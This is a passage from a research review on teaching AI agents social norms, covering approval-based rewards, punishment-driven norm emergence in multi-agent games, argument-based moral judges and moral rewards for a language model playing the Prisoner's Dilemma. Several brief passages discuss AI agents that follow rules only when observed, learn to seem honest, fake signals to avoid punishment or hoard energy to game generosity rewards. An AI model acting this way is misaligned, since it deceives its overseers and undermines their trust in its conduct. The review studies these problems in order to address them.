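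Two earlier methods for letting people train machines avoid Fido's loop by treating feedback differently. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, learns to predict the trainer's feedback, then picks the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback, without adding up future feedback. On Fido's path, a step forward always gets better feedback than a step back, so a TAMER learner goes home. But TAMER needs a teacher who comments on every step. If it trained with the caregiver in the grid, it would get no guidance four squares from the goal, because every available move there has a predicted feedback of zero.

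COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats feedback as a measure of how much better or worse an action was than the learner's usual behaviour. This fits another finding by Ho and colleagues, that people gradually give less praise as a dog improves, though they don't stop altogether. In COACH, praise makes an action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The learner therefore keeps its habits when the trainer stops giving feedback, but it also stops learning, so it would be in the same position as the frozen agent when the rooms change.

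### What children bring to the lesson

Critics argue that socialisation works on children because children are born ready for it. A chimpanzee raised in a loving human family receives many of the same smiles and frowns as a child but doesn't become a well-mannered adult, and a machine has even less in common with a child than a chimpanzee does.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner accept that learning values requires some innate motivation, and they assume a learner that is already "socially motivated". Their formula builds in this assumption by adding the caregiver's approval directly to the agent's utility. The simulation represents approval as the number 0.4, but a child sees a smile, and something in the child has to make that smile rewarding.

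*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites recent studies suggesting that circuits in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, signal an animal's social state to the reward system much as they signal hunger. This is some evidence for an inborn social drive, but not for a specific drive for approval. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a larger set of psychological mechanisms that lead people to learn the rules around them, follow them and punish people who don't. If children need the whole set, rewarding a machine for smiles would supply only part of what it lacks.

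Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies motivation in the brain, argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that the human brain has an innate "approval reward". It makes you feel good when another person seems to feel good, and bad when they seem to feel bad. The effect is strongest when the two of you are paying attention to each other. The reward then spreads to similar situations, including ones where you only imagine what the other person would think. On this account, people take pride in following norms when they are alone because they are imagining an admirer, often without noticing. The brain circuit that would produce this reward is still a hypothesis.

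Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot follows a rule. He predicts that the robot would develop something closer to a desire for people to notice it following rules than to pride in following them, and would break rules when it could do so unseen. Theriault, Young and Feldman Barrett (2021) draw a similar distinction in people, which they trace to Adam Smith. Someone who cared only about reputation would want only to appear to follow norms, but people also feel that they should meet others' expectations, even when they expect no reward.

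The internal social reward model is between the robot and Byrnes's account of people. It continues to reward the agent in private, so the agent wants more than to be noticed. But it learns from the rewards the caregiver gave. If a parent praises a tidy room and never looks under the bed, an accurate model will predict praise for pushing all the toys there, and a child with that model would keep doing it after leaving home. The caregiver in the grid saw everything, so the experiments can't show whether an agent would internalise the whole norm or only the part the caregiver could check.

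### Building the drive in

A natural reply to the critics is that a designer could give a machine the drives that children are born with. Byrnes is working on this idea, but expects a reinforcement learning agent to have no approval reward unless programmers deliberately write one, and says that nobody yet knows how. Language models, by contrast, already behave to some extent as if they had a drive for approval, because they learn by imitating people. Byrnes takes no side on whether that behaviour would last as the models become more powerful.

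Writing down a drive is easy if the designer knows what to measure. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents have a drive D, which can be the distance between their internal state and an ideal state, and their reward is

r = β(D before − D after),

where β sets the scale. If the ideal energy level is 10 and an agent eats enough to go from 6 to 9, its drive falls from 4 to 1, and with β at 1 it receives a reward of 3. A drive for approval could use the same formula. But the program can read its energy level from a variable, and it has no such variable for what a person thinks of it.

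In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes lists three things that a designer would need:

1. The machine must have concepts that correspond to human emotions, and the part of the program that computes rewards must be able to recognise them. Programmers might let the machine watch a great many videos of people, then search its internal activity for the concepts and label them.
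2. It must actually use these concepts when it encounters or thinks about a person.
3. Those thoughts must then trigger the reward, as they do in people.

No one has a full model of human emotions to guide the first step, and Byrnes has only tentative ideas for the other two.

Even a working drive would not settle whose feelings count. If its test for a person is too narrow, the machine may be as indifferent to some people as most of us are to bacteria. If the test is too broad, the machine may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People also disagree about whose feelings matter, for example whether those of flies do.

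Another difficulty is that human decency may depend on some slight chance of getting caught, which a far more capable machine could eliminate. Byrnes sees evidence for both sides. When tempted to lie, Byrnes thinks about being found out, which suggests that fear of exposure is much of what keeps Byrnes honest. But Byrnes is also willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public, which suggests that pride in being honest matters more than their reaction. Byrnes concludes that motives like this pride can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the designer sets them up correctly.

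A machine that wants a particular person's approval earns it by seeming honest, and Byrnes expects the machine to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from a drive that isn't social, a dislike of being confused. A machine that enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who share that enjoyment, then take pride in being clear and truthful with them. Byrnes admits that this is a convoluted way to make a machine honest, and that nobody would think of it without the human example.

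## Norms that arise from public punishment among learning agents

A group of learning agents with no caregiver can develop a norm if enough of them come to punish the same things. A caregiver who rewards sharing already has a norm to pass on, but this group starts with none, and the agents that react to each other's conduct are still learning themselves.

### Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate

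Suppose ten farmers share a flooded field. Each day, every farmer either helps dig a ditch or stays home. A farmer who digs loses 3 points but makes the field a little drier, which gives all ten farmers, including the digger, 1 point each.

| Other farmers digging | Payoff for digging | Payoff for staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

A farmer always gets 2 more by staying at home than by digging, so farmers who learn by trial and error will gradually learn to stay at home. Once all ten do, nobody digs and everyone gets 0, although they would get 7 each if they all dug. This is a social dilemma, in which each individual does better by not cooperating but everyone would do better if all cooperated. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known two-player version.

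Even farmers who are all willing to dig can fail to drain the field. Suppose the ditch could drain north or south, and a day's digging in one direction cancels a day's digging in the other. If five farmers dig each way, the field stays flooded and everyone ends up with −3, which is worse than if nobody had dug.

Punishment can make digging the better choice if staying at home reliably brings a penalty of more than 2. But punishing people takes effort too. If it lowers the punisher's payoff by 1, each farmer would rather leave it to somebody else, so the original problem returns with punishing in place of digging. The farmers also have to punish the same behavior, because penalties won't help if the northern and southern diggers punish each other.

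If a designer wrote a penalty for idleness directly into each agent's reward, the norm would come from the designer rather than the group.

### An agent that punishes with its group

Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a motive to punish whatever the group punishes, but the agents had to learn what that was. Each agent can "zap" others at close range. Whenever an agent has another in range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it zapped, and every agent can learn from the record. Not zapping counts as approval. The researchers compare the record to gossip, or to a database where self-driving cars could look up what makes local drivers honk.

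Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play the game, and the program collects the records.
2. Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability Ψ that the group would punish the agent in view.
3. The agent's policy receives the classifier's verdict along with its view of the game. The verdict is "punish" if Ψ is at least 0.5 and "don't punish" otherwise.
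4. If the agent zaps someone, it gains an extra reward α when the verdict was "punish" and loses β when it was "don't punish". If it doesn't zap, it gets no extra reward.
5. The agent adjusts its policy to collect more of the game's rewards and these extra rewards combined.

Vinitsky and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 0.4 in one game, and α to 1 and β to 2 in the other. The extra reward doesn't depend on whether the agent itself obeys, so agents comply only because others zap them when they don't. By contrast, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal social reward model rewards an agent for its own good conduct and gives it no reason to police anyone else's.

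The classifier's training helps explain how a weak habit can turn into a norm. Zaps are rare, so the program draws 32 zaps and 1,024 decisions not to zap at a time and gives the two groups equal weight. As a result, the classifier returns "punish" for any type of agent that the others zap more often than average, even if they usually leave it alone. Suppose half the agents are grey and half are red, and agents zap grey ones 6% of the time and red ones 3%. A perfectly trained classifier would put Ψ at about 0.58 for grey and 0.40 for red. Zapping a grey agent would then add α to the zapper's reward and zapping a red one would subtract β, so the gap between the two zap rates would tend to widen.

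### Berries and pollution

Both games run on Melting Pot, like the orchard of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan. In the first, 16 agents share 384 berry sites, which can be red, green or blue. Agents can eat berries or replant a site in a different colour, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. Eight agents get a reward of 2 for eating a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight get 2 for a green one, so no agent prefers blue.

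The published growth rates give a rough idea of what is at stake. These figures assume that agents eat every berry promptly and that each berry goes to an agent at random:

| Field | Berries per 1,000 steps | Total reward for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts red, green and blue | 123 | 164 |
| All blue | 369 | 369 |
| All red or all green | 369 | 553 |

The agents therefore have a coordination problem, because they need to agree on a colour, and a free-rider problem, because each would rather eat than plant. The second game has the same structure. Agents eat apples, which grow faster the more one of two types of pollution outweighs the other. The agents must therefore agree on which type to clean, and then spend time cleaning it instead of eating.

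In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and tends to turn grey if it eats without working. The classifier can therefore spot a free rider from a single image. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to seeing chocolate all over a child's face and concluding that the child stole a cookie.

### When a good norm, a poor one or none emerged

The researchers compared these groups with groups that used the same learning algorithm but had no extra reward for punishing in line with the group. They ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. With the extra reward, the most common berry colour covered more than half the sites on average, and the group earned more in total, even after subtracting the penalties from zaps. In the pollution game, agents with the extra reward also settled on one type to clean and earned more.

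The number of zaps was about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from how agents used zaps. In the berry game, they did more to discourage free-riding and planting the second most common colour.

The group's choice of colour depended partly on chance. If agents happened to plant blue early and punish those who weren't planting, their classifiers learned to approve of blue, and the group settled on a colour that nobody preferred. By the figures in the table, this norm is worth a third less than a red one but more than twice as much as an even mix, because the agents still work together. Punishment can support poor norms among people too, according to *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*.

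Sometimes no lasting norm emerged. One group in the berry game fell back into complete free-riding. In the pollution game, rewards rose quickly and then collapsed if the classifiers kept learning throughout. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this by freezing them after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. They suggest two possible reasons for the collapse. Agents may have kept zapping cooperative agents by accident, which trained the classifiers to label cooperation as disapproved. Or the norm may have worked so well that violations disappeared from the records and the classifiers lost the ability to recognise them. Freezing solves either problem but prevents the classifiers from learning a new norm if circumstances change.

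Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than the comparison groups, though not as well as agents with access to a public record of every zap. Setting both α and β to 0.9 reduced the benefit only slightly, even though an agent could then gain from zapping against the norm if doing so won it an extra apple, which is worth 1.

The colours helped a great deal, however, and few real norms come with such a clear signal. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents also learned to fake the signal by constantly recolouring berries so that they wouldn't look like free riders. The researchers fixed this by making agents less likely to turn grey as the field approached a single colour. A public record of punishments could also cause problems outside games. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, consider a scenario in which norms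 among AI agents in a welfare system lead to implicit social scoring.

### Silly rules as practice

Many human norms seem to have no practical use, such as rules about which hand to eat with or what to wear to a funeral. Researchers call these "silly rules", though the people who follow them often take them seriously. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) found that such a rule can help a group of artificial agents learn to enforce useful rules.

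In the study's game, eight agents at a time look for berries of 24 colours. Each berry gives a reward of 4, but the pink ones are poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent starts to get only 1 from each berry. An agent can't easily learn by itself that pink berries are poisonous, because it has eaten many other berries by the time the poison takes effect. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a loss 100 steps away also counts for only about 37% as much as an immediate one.

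A taboo on pink berries brings the bad consequences forward. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see the mark itself. The others can zap it, with these effects:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Some populations had no taboo, some had a taboo on poisonous pink berries, and some had both that taboo and one on a harmless berry. Agents learned to avoid the poison only in populations with the pink taboo. Their groups also earned more reward than groups without a taboo, even though each punishment lowered the group's total reward by 20.

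The second taboo leads agents to punish each other for eating good food. Even so, in the middle of training, groups with both taboos earned more total reward than groups with only the pink one, because they avoided the poison better. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods, and the difference was significant in three of them, or in two after a correction for multiple comparisons.

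Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which agents learn. Agents first stop zapping innocent agents, then become good at chasing and zapping marked ones, and only then learn to avoid taboo berries, once eating them reliably brings punishment. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whichever taboo was broken, so a second taboo gives agents more practice. Agents must learn to avoid each taboo berry separately, but this becomes easier when punishment is quick and certain.

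To test what individual agents had learned, the researchers switched off learning and put each one in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked agent for up to 30 steps. Agents from groups with two taboos zapped the marked agent more readily and were less inclined to eat the pink berry. Among the 15 populations with only the pink taboo, those that punished more readily early on were much better at avoiding the poisonous berry later (a correlation of −0.86 between early punishing and later eating). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant.

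In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020), the extra taboo tended to help more when the poison took longer to act or there were more types of berry, but the benefit didn't rise steadily with either. Some groups with one taboo also relapsed into zapping innocent agents, while those with two didn't.

The result depends on the designers' decision to have the environment mark offenders and reward agents for punishing them. The mark looked the same whichever taboo an agent had broken, so practice with one taboo almost certainly helped with the other. Among people, the skill may not transfer this way, and those who are good at noticing the wrong shoes at a funeral may be no better at noticing embezzlement. If each taboo had its own mark, or none, the agents would have had to learn to recognise each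 offence separately, and the silly rule might have helped much less.

### Silly rules as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) had already proposed a different benefit in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, which is that silly rules let people see whether a group enforces its rules.

Suppose a newcomer to a town wants to know whether people there would act against theft, and thinks the chances are even. In a town that enforces its rules, bystanders challenge 80% of offenders, and in a lax town they challenge 20%. Seeing a thief challenged would raise the newcomer's belief that the town enforces its rules from 0.50 to 0.80, but thefts are rare and the newcomer might wait months to see one. If the town also has a rule against wearing hats indoors, people will break it every day. Seeing three hat-wearers challenged as well as the thief would raise the belief above 0.99. If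 the newcomer instead saw no thefts and three hat-wearers whom nobody challenged, the belief would fall to about 0.02.

In the simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents can stay in a group or leave for a safer but possibly less rewarding life outside it. After a shock to confidence in enforcement, groups with silly rules were better at keeping members, as long as the rules weren't too burdensome. According to the abstract, such groups are also more adaptable. This fits the hat example, where a newcomer would quickly see from the hats that enforcement had broken down.

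The argument depends on the assumption that people who enforce one rule tend to enforce the others. If a town enforced its rules about hats but ignored theft, newcomers who saw the hat rules enforced would wrongly expect theft to be punished too. Where the assumption holds, a machine has reason to take pointless rules seriously. A robot that ignored every rule that had no obvious benefit would misjudge how people react, and if nobody challenged it, onlookers might start to doubt that the important rules are enforced.

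### Sanctions as information

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' account, a sanction is useful because of what onlookers learn from it, though their agents still weigh gains and losses. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, go further and try to explain norms without any reward signal. Several of these researchers, including Köster, also worked on the berry experiments.

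They model a person as something like a language model trained on the person's culture. This model, p, takes in the situation, the person's sense of identity and any relevant memories, and produces the most likely continuation. In effect, it predicts what someone like this does in a situation like this. It does not calculate which action would bring the greatest reward.

A sanction s is then a piece of information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely. If a′ is the disapproved action, a is the alternative and c is the context, then

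p(a′ | c) < p(a | c) once s is part of the context, although p(a′ | c) > p(a | c) without it.

Suppose a library visitor who gets a phone call would answer it at their desk with probability 0.7 and go outside with probability 0.3. If seeing a reader scold someone else changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the scolding was a sanction. Read strictly, the definition excludes a scolding that only lowers the probability of answering at the desk from 0.9 to 0.6, which leaves it the more likely choice. Under a related definition, people are sensitive to a sanction if adding memories of it to their minds makes the disapproved act less likely by any amount. Those memories can be of one stranger scolding another.

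In this theory, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. Conduct is normative when people who are mostly strangers to one another share a convention of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative. If only one family disapproves of phones at dinner, that is a house rule and not a norm in this sense.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their account handles several things that are hard for standard reinforcement learning, including learning from sanctions on third parties. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears it and suffers no penalty, but your friend may judge the next prime minister differently. An ordinary reinforcement learner in your friend's place would learn nothing from the remark because it brings no reward. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*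 provides evidence that people also learn from watching sanctions, reporting that observers adjust how they themselves punish.

The meaning of a sanction can also depend on convention. The same harmless hand gesture may be a grave insult in one country and mean nothing in another. A modeller who uses rewards has to decide in advance how bad the gesture feels, whereas in this theory people learn its meaning from their culture. People's tastes can change in the same way, as they form new memories and meet different people.

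Reward-based agents can also learn from punishments they only observe. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues do this because their classifiers learn from zaps between other agents. But the agents needed a separate module for this, and the researchers had to choose α and β by hand. Leibo and colleagues object to this sort of choice because small changes to such numbers can greatly change the results. They consider their own theory simpler because it uses a single mechanism, prediction, instead of a reward maximiser plus a list of what counts as rewarding.

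The theory's single mechanism is simple, but the theory assumes that it has already absorbed a whole culture, including its norms. Leibo and colleagues accept that they have less to say about where culture originally came from, whereas the agents of Vinitsky and colleagues start with no norms and develop some. Leibo and colleagues also present their main predictions about groups as conjectures. They predict that established norms tend to last and that newcomers adopt them, but reward-based theories predict both as well.

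### How to tell the two views apart

Most sanctions both hurt and inform, so an experiment has to separate the two effects. A library could charge £2 for taking a call in the reading room and call it a fine one month and a fee the next. A visitor who responded only to the cost would take the same number of calls in both months. If the message matters more, the fee should deter fewer people, because it suggests that calls are acceptable if you pay.

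*Punish and Voice* describes a similar experiment, in which people played a game much like the farmers' dilemma. Some could punish others, some could send messages about how people ought to behave, and some could do both. Punishment increased cooperation when it came with such a message. The study explains this with a model in which people consider both their own interests and how prominent the norm is, so it supports neither a pure cost theory nor a pure information theory.

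Researchers can also test how sanctions affect onlookers by giving language models information about them without attaching any reward. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), language-model agents put more trust in players who had paid to punish someone for mistreating a third person, as human participants had in an earlier experiment, but only when the agents' design included an explicit step for thinking about the other player. This shows that information about a sanction can by itself change an onlooker's behaviour. However, the models' training data may have included accounts of the human experiment, which is one reason *Reading the Room* (2026) tests models on invented norms.

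One might also tell an agent that nobody can punish it any more and see whether it still complies. A simple reward maximiser would stop, while a pattern-completing agent might carry on because that is what people like it do. Neither result would decide between the two theories, because a reward theorist could explain continued compliance by adding a built-in reward for conformity, and Leibo and colleagues could explain cheating by pointing out that many people in human culture cheat when they think they can get away with it. They don't deny that incentives matter, and they maintain that their theory can reproduce whatever reward-based theories explain, but accommodating more outcomes also makes the theory harder to test.

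A better test would use a sanction that is unpleasant but signals approval. For example, a community might congratulate generous people by throwing cold water over them. A newcomer who has only watched this happen should become less generous if the soaking matters only because it is unpleasant, but more generous if it works as information about what the community approves of. A reward theorist could also predict the second result, but only by adding a reward for being congratulated and specifying its size before seeing what the newcomer does.

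## Rewards from judging agents and from built-in moral payoffs

The agents in the berry games had to work out among themselves which behavior to punish. A designer can decide this in advance, either by adding judging agents that have moral rules or by including a moral payoff in each learner's reward. The learner then only has to learn to meet a standard that someone else has chosen.

### Maps of situations and actions

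*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) presents two algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, for agents that must keep adapting as a society's moral views change. Both combine unsupervised learning with reinforcement learning. The unsupervised part organises situations and actions, not ethical rules, so neither algorithm combines discovering the structure of ethical rules with learning from social reward, which nobody seems to have done.

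Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action, which is impractical when there are too many possible actions. Chaput and colleagues wanted agents that manage a building's electricity, where each action sets the amounts to consume, store, buy and so on. If an agent could set just two of these amounts to any whole number of watt-hours from 0 to 1,000, the table would need about a million columns.

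A self-organising map shrinks the table. The map is a small grid of cells, each with a prototype, which is a list of numbers describing a typical situation. When a situation comes up, the program finds the cell with the closest prototype and moves that prototype towards the situation, along with those of neighbouring cells, which move a little. The prototypes gradually spread over the situations that occur, much like the centres in k-means.

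According to *Chapter 4 Learning behaviours*, from Chaput's thesis, the best version of QSOM had 144 cells for situations and a second map with 9 cells for actions, so its table had only 1,296 entries. One step, with that version's settings and some invented numbers, goes like this:

1. The agent finds the cell closest to its current situation and looks up the nine estimates in that row.
2. It picks an action cell at random, favouring those with higher estimates. Suppose the chosen cell has an estimate of 5.0, and its prototype is to buy 0.50 of the maximum amount of energy.
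3. It adds some random noise, in case a slightly different action is better, and buys 0.55.
4. It receives a reward of 0.8 and reaches a situation where the best estimate is also 5.0. With γ at 0.9, the action turned out to be worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.3.
5. Because 5.3 is more than 5.0, the program moves the action's prototype a fifth of the way towards what the agent did, from 0.50 to 0.51. Otherwise it would leave the prototype alone.
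6. It moves the estimate 60% of the way from 5.0 to 5.3, which gives 5.18. It also adjusts neighbouring entries, on the assumption that similar actions in similar situations have similar values.
7. It moves the situation's prototype halfway towards the situation the agent was in.

Self-organising maps usually change less over time, so they are stable but cannot react to a sudden change. Chaput therefore kept QSOM's learning rates constant. QDSOM uses a "dynamic" map, which changes more when a new situation is far from every prototype.

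The cells in the first map represent situations, which might include a winter evening with a nearly empty battery, rather than moral rules such as one against waste. If two situations fall into the same cell, the agent uses the same estimates for both, even if they differ morally and its judges would treat them differently.

### Learning to share electricity

The agents live in a simulated neighbourhood with its own small electricity grid. The smaller version has 20 households, 5 offices and a school, and the larger has about 100 buildings. The agents' energy needs come from real consumption records, and there usually isn't enough energy for everyone. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* lists what an agent observes, including the hour, its own battery and comfort, and the neighbourhood's equity and waste. The agent's six choices are how much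 energy to take from the local grid, draw from its battery, store, give away, buy from the national grid and sell.

The first experiments used mathematical formulas, not judging agents, to set the rewards. Most of these rewards were difference rewards, which compare how well the group did with how well it would have done if the agent hadn't acted. An agent that contributes nothing therefore can't earn a good reward from its neighbours' efforts.

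Chaput compared the algorithms with DDPG, a standard method based on neural networks, and MADDPG, a version in which agents share data during training. These are the average scores in the small neighbourhood over a year with seasons, where 1 is roughly the best possible:

| What the reward covers | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-consumption throughout | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
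| Over-consumption, plus equity after 2,000 steps | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus comfort after 6,000 steps | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

QSOM was significantly better than the other three in most comparisons, though DDPG matched it on over-consumption in three of the four scenarios. Chaput takes the last two rows as evidence that the new algorithms adapt to changing morals. But three of the four algorithms scored higher when the standard changed than when it stayed the same, so the new parts of the standard were probably just easier to satisfy. On equity alone, every algorithm except MADDPG scored at least 0.99. A more informative test would compare agents after a change with agents trained on the new standard from the start.

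### Judges that hold moral rules

*Chapter 5 Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* replaces the formulas with four judging agents, one each for security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability.

In one version, the judges apply logical rules. For example, buying up to 100 watts from the national grid supports the neighbourhood's independence, and buying more undermines it. A judge marks each of an agent's six choices as moral, immoral or neutral, and its score is

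moral marks / (moral marks + immoral marks),

or 0.5 if every mark is neutral. The agent's reward is the average of the judges' scores. If one judge gives a single moral mark and another gives one moral and two immoral marks, their scores are 1 and 1/3, and the reward is 2/3.

Such rules are easier for people to read than a formula, but they give the learner less guidance. For example, an agent that cuts its purchases from 500 watts to 200 gets the same mark as before because it is still over the limit.

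As an intern, Alcaraz worked on another version, in which each judge has a graph of arguments for and against an agent's conduct, and one argument can defeat another. For example, the argument that an agent consumed more than average counts against it, but is defeated if the agent had been short of energy for some time. The designers supplied this exception by hand. Alcaraz's thesis also has artificial advisors that debate norms.

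The graphs also help against reward hacking. For example, an agent might hoard energy in one step so that it can give it away in the next and be rewarded for generosity. A designer can detect this by checking which arguments applied at each step, then add an argument about hoarding that defeats the one about giving.

Arguments can defeat each other only within a single judge's graph, so the way the program combines the judges' scores determines how it handles a conflict between two values. Chaput tried three methods. Averaging lets a high score on affordability make up for a low one on inclusiveness. Taking the lowest score forces the agent to work on its weakest value, but if a badly designed judge can never give more than 0.2, the agent may stop getting feedback on the other values. The third method picks one judge's score at random, with low scores more likely to be chosen. With scores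 of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the agent would receive the 0.1 three quarters of the time.

To simulate moral change, Chaput started some runs with only the affordability judge and added the others at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. In other runs, Chaput started with all four judges and removed three at the same steps. With the argument-based judges, scores exceeded 0.9 in every configuration, and QDSOM usually did better than QSOM, the reverse of the earlier result. With the logical judges, agents scored nearly 1 on affordability and on security of supply when either was the only value, but only about 0.5 on inclusiveness. A judge also gives 0.5 when it makes no judgment, so it is hard to tell how much the agents learned about inclusiveness.

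Chaput calls this a proof of concept and ran no other algorithms with the judges. The runs that removed judges are also a weak test of adaptation, because they ended with only the affordability judge, which is easy for agents to satisfy.

### Moral payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A designer can do without judges and calculate a moral reward directly from what happens. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with a language model that played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows their points, along with two possible moral rewards:

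| Model | Opponent | Model's points | Opponent's points | Utilitarian reward | Fairness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone, so the utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it follows a norm. Tennant and colleagues chose the norm "do not defect against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round" and subtracted 3 whenever the model broke it. This reward isn't in the table because it depends on the previous round.

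Virtue ethics judges the character that an act shows, which is harder to turn into a payoff. The last column shows one attempt, a fairness reward equal to 1 − |difference in points| / total points. This reward is equally high whether both players cooperate or both defect, so it gives two players who keep defecting no reason to stop.

The fine-tuning study did not include virtue ethics, but *MoralReason* (2025) did. It trained language models to reason about moral dilemmas according to a chosen ethical theory. Deontological training raised the model's score for deontological choices on unfamiliar dilemmas by 0.450, to 0.657. Utilitarian training also worked, but virtue ethics remained a challenge.

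### Training a language model on the payoffs

Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, a small model with about two billion parameters. To keep it from repeating text about the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training data, they didn't name the game and called the moves "action1" and "action2". They deducted 6 points for any other answer. They trained the model for 1,000 episodes and repeated the training with five random seeds.

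The main opponent played tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. The results depended on the reward:

- With the game's own points as its reward, the model learned to defect.
- With the deontological reward, it almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated. It also came to cooperate in general, though the norm allows defecting against a defector.
- With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate, and so did its opponent.
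- With the game's points and the deontological penalty combined, it cooperated about half the time but still avoided breaking the norm.

The payoffs explain much of this. Defecting always earns the model one extra point in the current round, whatever the opponent does, so a penalty of 3 easily outweighs the gain, but a penalty of 0.5 would not. Cooperating always adds 2 to the players' combined points, so a utilitarian model can do well here without responding to its opponent's moves.

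In the first result, the model defected against tit-for-tat, even though a selfish player with some patience would cooperate. Cooperating brings 3 points every round, while defecting brings 4 once and then 1 per round, so cooperating is better whenever γ is above one third. The defection suggests that the model had learned to favor immediate points and was short-sighted as well as selfish.

To see whether moral rewards could undo this, the researchers trained the model on the game's points for 500 episodes and then on one of the moral rewards for another 500. It cooperated more during the second half, though less than models that had received moral rewards throughout. In later tests, it played much like those models. The researchers call this "unlearning", meaning that the model's priorities changed, not that it forgot how to play selfishly. When two copies of the model trained against each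 other, the results were similar, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

### Did the model learn a principle?

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other two-player games, with renamed moves and an opponent that played at random. They measured moral regret, which is the highest moral reward available minus the moral reward the model got.

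The deontological model transferred well. In all the games, it mostly defected after a defection but almost never against a cooperator. The utilitarian model also had low regret by the deontological standard, but only because it cooperated nearly all the time and so rarely broke the norm against defecting.

The utilitarian model always cooperated, which led to poor combined scores, the measure it was trained to maximise, in the three games that depend on coordination. It did worst in one where the players have to defect to get the highest combined score. The rules "cooperate" and "maximise the total" lead to the same move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the training could not distinguish them, and the model seems to have learned the simpler one.

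At least part of what the model learned was a habit tied to the names of the moves, "action1" and "action2". Its behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two names after training. It also tended to repeat its learned pattern in unrelated prompts that used the same names but had no payoffs, especially if they mentioned a game or another agent's previous action.

*Pedagogical Games* tests transfer to situations much less like the training. A language model trained only on numerical games with moral rewards took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. But this worked only when the training used repeated public goods games, in which each contribution benefits the whole group, and when the games suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games, a family that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, did not transfer in this way.

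### Combining several principles

Tennant and colleagues mostly trained the model on one moral principle at a time, but following any single principle can lead to actions that most people would reject. Maximising the total payoff, for example, can mean treating a minority unfairly. To avoid this, an earlier study, *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024), rewarded agents for improving the position of whoever was worst off. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) went further and combined several principles in a method called PriENE.

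A PriENE agent pursues its own reward, as any Q-learner does, which covers egoism. After each action, it also checks everyone's well-being against three principles:

- utilitarianism, which looks at the total;
- maximin, which looks at the lowest individual level;
- egalitarianism, which adds up how far each individual is from the average.

Each of the three principles produces a positive signal if things got better, a negative signal if they got worse, and a neutral signal if they stayed the same. The agent adds the average of the three signals to its ordinary reward.

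Suppose three agents have well-being of 6, 3 and 3, and each signal is +1 for an improvement, −1 for a decline and 0 for no change. If the richest agent eats another berry and rises to 7, the total improves, the lowest level stays the same and inequality grows. The signals cancel out, so the agent gets only its ordinary reward. If it throws a berry to a poorer agent instead, making the levels 5, 4 and 3, only equality improves, and it gains a third of a point. Because the signals reflect the direction of a change but not its size, a slight increase in the total can cancel out a large increase in inequality.

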